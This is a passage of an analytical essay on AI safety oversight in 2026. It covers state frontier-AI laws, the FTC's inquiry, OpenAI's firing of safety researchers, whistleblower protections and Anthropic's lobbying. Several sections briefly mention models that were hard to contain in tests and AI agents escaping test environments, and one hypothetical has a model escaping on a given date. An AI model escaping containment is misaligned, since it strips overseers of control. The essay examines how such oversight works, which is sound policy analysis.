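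The result in New York would probably be the same at first. Its new oversight office can write further rules and require more reporting, so it might later make companies publish the underlying test results. That would help outsiders criticise a weak threshold, though the office still could not block the model.

In Illinois the first developer would also have to hire an auditor. Cooley explains that the auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and recommends improvements where appropriate. A good auditor might discover that the company had left two successful volunteers out of its total, which a published summary would not reveal. But if the count were correct, the auditor could still have to report that the company had complied, even if the auditor thought the 50 percent threshold was absurd. The auditor could object to the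 threshold in the recommendations, but the company would not have to follow them.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so the European Commission could reject a company's own threshold and find that meeting it was not enough. The Commission would need staff who could defend a better threshold against the company's experts.

An inspector who checked Clifford's shipowner against his own maintenance schedule would have passed him if the schedule allowed rotten planks. Legislators had a reason not to set thresholds themselves, because nobody knew what the right ones were. A bad legal threshold might have been hard to change, and publication at least lets experts compare companies' thresholds and embarrass the companies with the weakest ones. That argument is weaker now than in 2023 because companies have several years of test results.

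### What the Federal Trade Commission can ask

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and has no special authority over AI safety, but it can compel companies to hand over documents. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

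The inquiry rests on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim can be deceptive even if the company believes it, and the FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This is close to Clifford's standard. If a developer tells customers that its agents can't escape a closed test environment, the FTC can ask what evidence the company had when it said so.

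But the claim must matter to customers. A company that openly warns that its models could cause a catastrophe has not deceived anyone about that danger, and it has no customers to mislead about a model that only its own staff use. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. To use this power against a dangerous release, the agency would have to prove that the harm was likely, and experts disagree about that. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

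Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its model design. But a government can use an inquiry as punishment, and the judge in the Defense Department dispute had found probable retaliation against Anthropic. No public evidence shows that the FTC had a similar motive, and the agency also made demands of OpenAI. Still, the FTC would be easier to trust if it published the findings behind any settlement and the evidence for them.

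### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell outsiders what to ask for. They know which tests a company skipped and which warnings managers ignored, but they may lose their jobs for saying so.

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the way the company had explained the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

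Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

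Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether a manager had approved it, and what happened to employees in other departments who did something similar. OpenAI has not made this public, and it could not disclose all of it without revealing the information it says it wants to protect.

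Even if the company was right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. METR's study of Anthropic relied partly on staff interviews, and employees who have seen colleagues dismissed over contact with an evaluator will probably say less. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, but their letter does not oblige him to do anything.

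### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 might give the researchers only limited help. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may include all three. But the protection applies when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for telling METR about a danger, SB 53 may not protect him, though it might if he had raised the same danger with his manager.

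The definition also leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem first. An engineer who sees strange network traffic may have no formal responsibility for safety. A more general California law protects other workers who report legal violations, but a frightening test result may not involve one.

SB 53 is fairly strong where it does apply. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order temporary protection and must consider how the case might frighten other employees. A lawsuit could also force both sides to produce documents that no outsider can currently get.

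SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. This gives the board evidence not selected by managers. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" when employees campaigned for better protection in 2024. An anonymous report is useful only if the board reads it and its details do not identify the author.

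Employees elsewhere have less protection. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, though the state has a general whistleblower law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois will protect employees who raise AI safety concerns. But Wilson Sonsini notes that people cannot sue under the Illinois law, so an employee would depend on the attorney general to take up the case.

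### What employees know and what they believe

Safety staff have been leaving OpenAI for years. Jan Leike, whose team worked on controlling future AI systems, and Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for AGI, both left in 2024, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI disbanded a later safety-related team in February 2026. That month a researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and a safety executive lost her job after opposing a plan for AI erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

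Researchers at frontier developers change jobs often, and rivals pay a great deal to recruit them, so the list of departures may look worse than it is. It would be more informative if compared with the departure rate for OpenAI's other senior staff. Those who left also gave different reasons, and a resignation over advertising is little evidence of whether the company can contain a dangerous model.

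In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for failures in the company's safety methods, stayed, though Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Both men seem to think the danger is great, but they disagree about whether someone who believes that should keep working at Anthropic, and so about the fourth premise of the case for building.

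The fear that Anthropic's employees share is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply there. If they were afraid before they were hired, their warnings are not independent of one another. OpenAI attracted such people too. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees told California's leaders that they had joined the company to make its powerful systems safe. Insiders who criticise a developer may have rejected its strategy but kept its beliefs about where AI is heading.

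Outsiders should give more weight to employees' reports of specific events than to their forecasts. If an employee says that a model escaped on a particular date, somebody can check the claim against the logs. There is no way to check an employee's estimate that the risk of extinction is 10 percent. The employee may know more than the public, but may also have formed the estimate before taking the job.

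*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

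Readers cannot tell how many employees "many" means or what they had seen. Some may have been repeating what colleagues told them. But people whose shares would lose value if releases stopped had a financial reason to keep quiet, and the companies' replies did not dismiss the concern.

California officials may be able to check part of the employees' account. If either company has assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal models, it should have sent a summary to the state's emergency services office. The office could compare that summary with the employees' account and ask the company about any differences. But the law does not clearly allow the office to demand the test results, and the public cannot read the summary.

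### What lobbying shows about motives

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how the US government regulates aircraft.

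None of the three states has this power. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model's deployment but not its training, so it would do little about a model that was dangerous inside the company. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary but should wait until the danger was clearer.

A company risks little by supporting a proposal that may never become law, so Anthropic's record on actual bills is better evidence. Amodei writes that the company helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But these laws would have required relatively little new work from Anthropic, while less open rivals would have had to catch up. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough.

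The record on a stricter bill is more mixed. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. Anthropic objected that the state should not enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain and did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

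Two years later Amodei wanted the government to block dangerous models before they caused harm. He attributes the change to new evidence, above all the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. He argues that in 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a law written too early might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. This defence is reasonable, but a critic could answer that Anthropic was much smaller in 2024 and came to support strict rules once it could easily afford them. Amodei would have a better reply if the company had said in 2024 which test results would make it support a power to block releases. This is Alexander's question again, and Anthropic's published position at the time was only that rules could become more precise as the risks became clearer.

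The charge that Anthropic wants rules to shut out competitors, known as regulatory capture, is weak against state laws whose main duties exempt small companies. But those laws could still favour the largest developers. If complying cost every large developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, but less than 0.04 percent for one earning $14 billion. The larger company would have an advantage, though a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The charge is stronger against Amodei's June proposal, which he describes with a threshold for computing power but none for revenue. Mandatory tests could delay a small company's only product, and the organisations most likely to be approved as testers already know Anthropic well.

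Companies can also capture regulation by making it weaker. New York's law originally required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version dropped that requirement and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. These changes brought the law closer to California's, which makes it easier for companies to follow both, but they also made New York's law much cheaper to break. The published versions of a bill show what changed, but usually not which company asked for it.

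Illinois is a partial exception. The local news site Rewind 93.5 reports that legislators changed SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic, a safety group, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Anthropic supported the bill, which will force it to pay for an audit every year, so it was not simply trying to escape outside scrutiny. But clearer rules on auditors could be used to exclude incompetent ones or to limit the choice to friendly ones, and rules on confidential information could be used to protect trade secrets or to hide embarrassing findings. If Anthropic published the wording it had asked for, readers of the first audit reports in 2028 could see whether any redactions relied on amendments it had requested.
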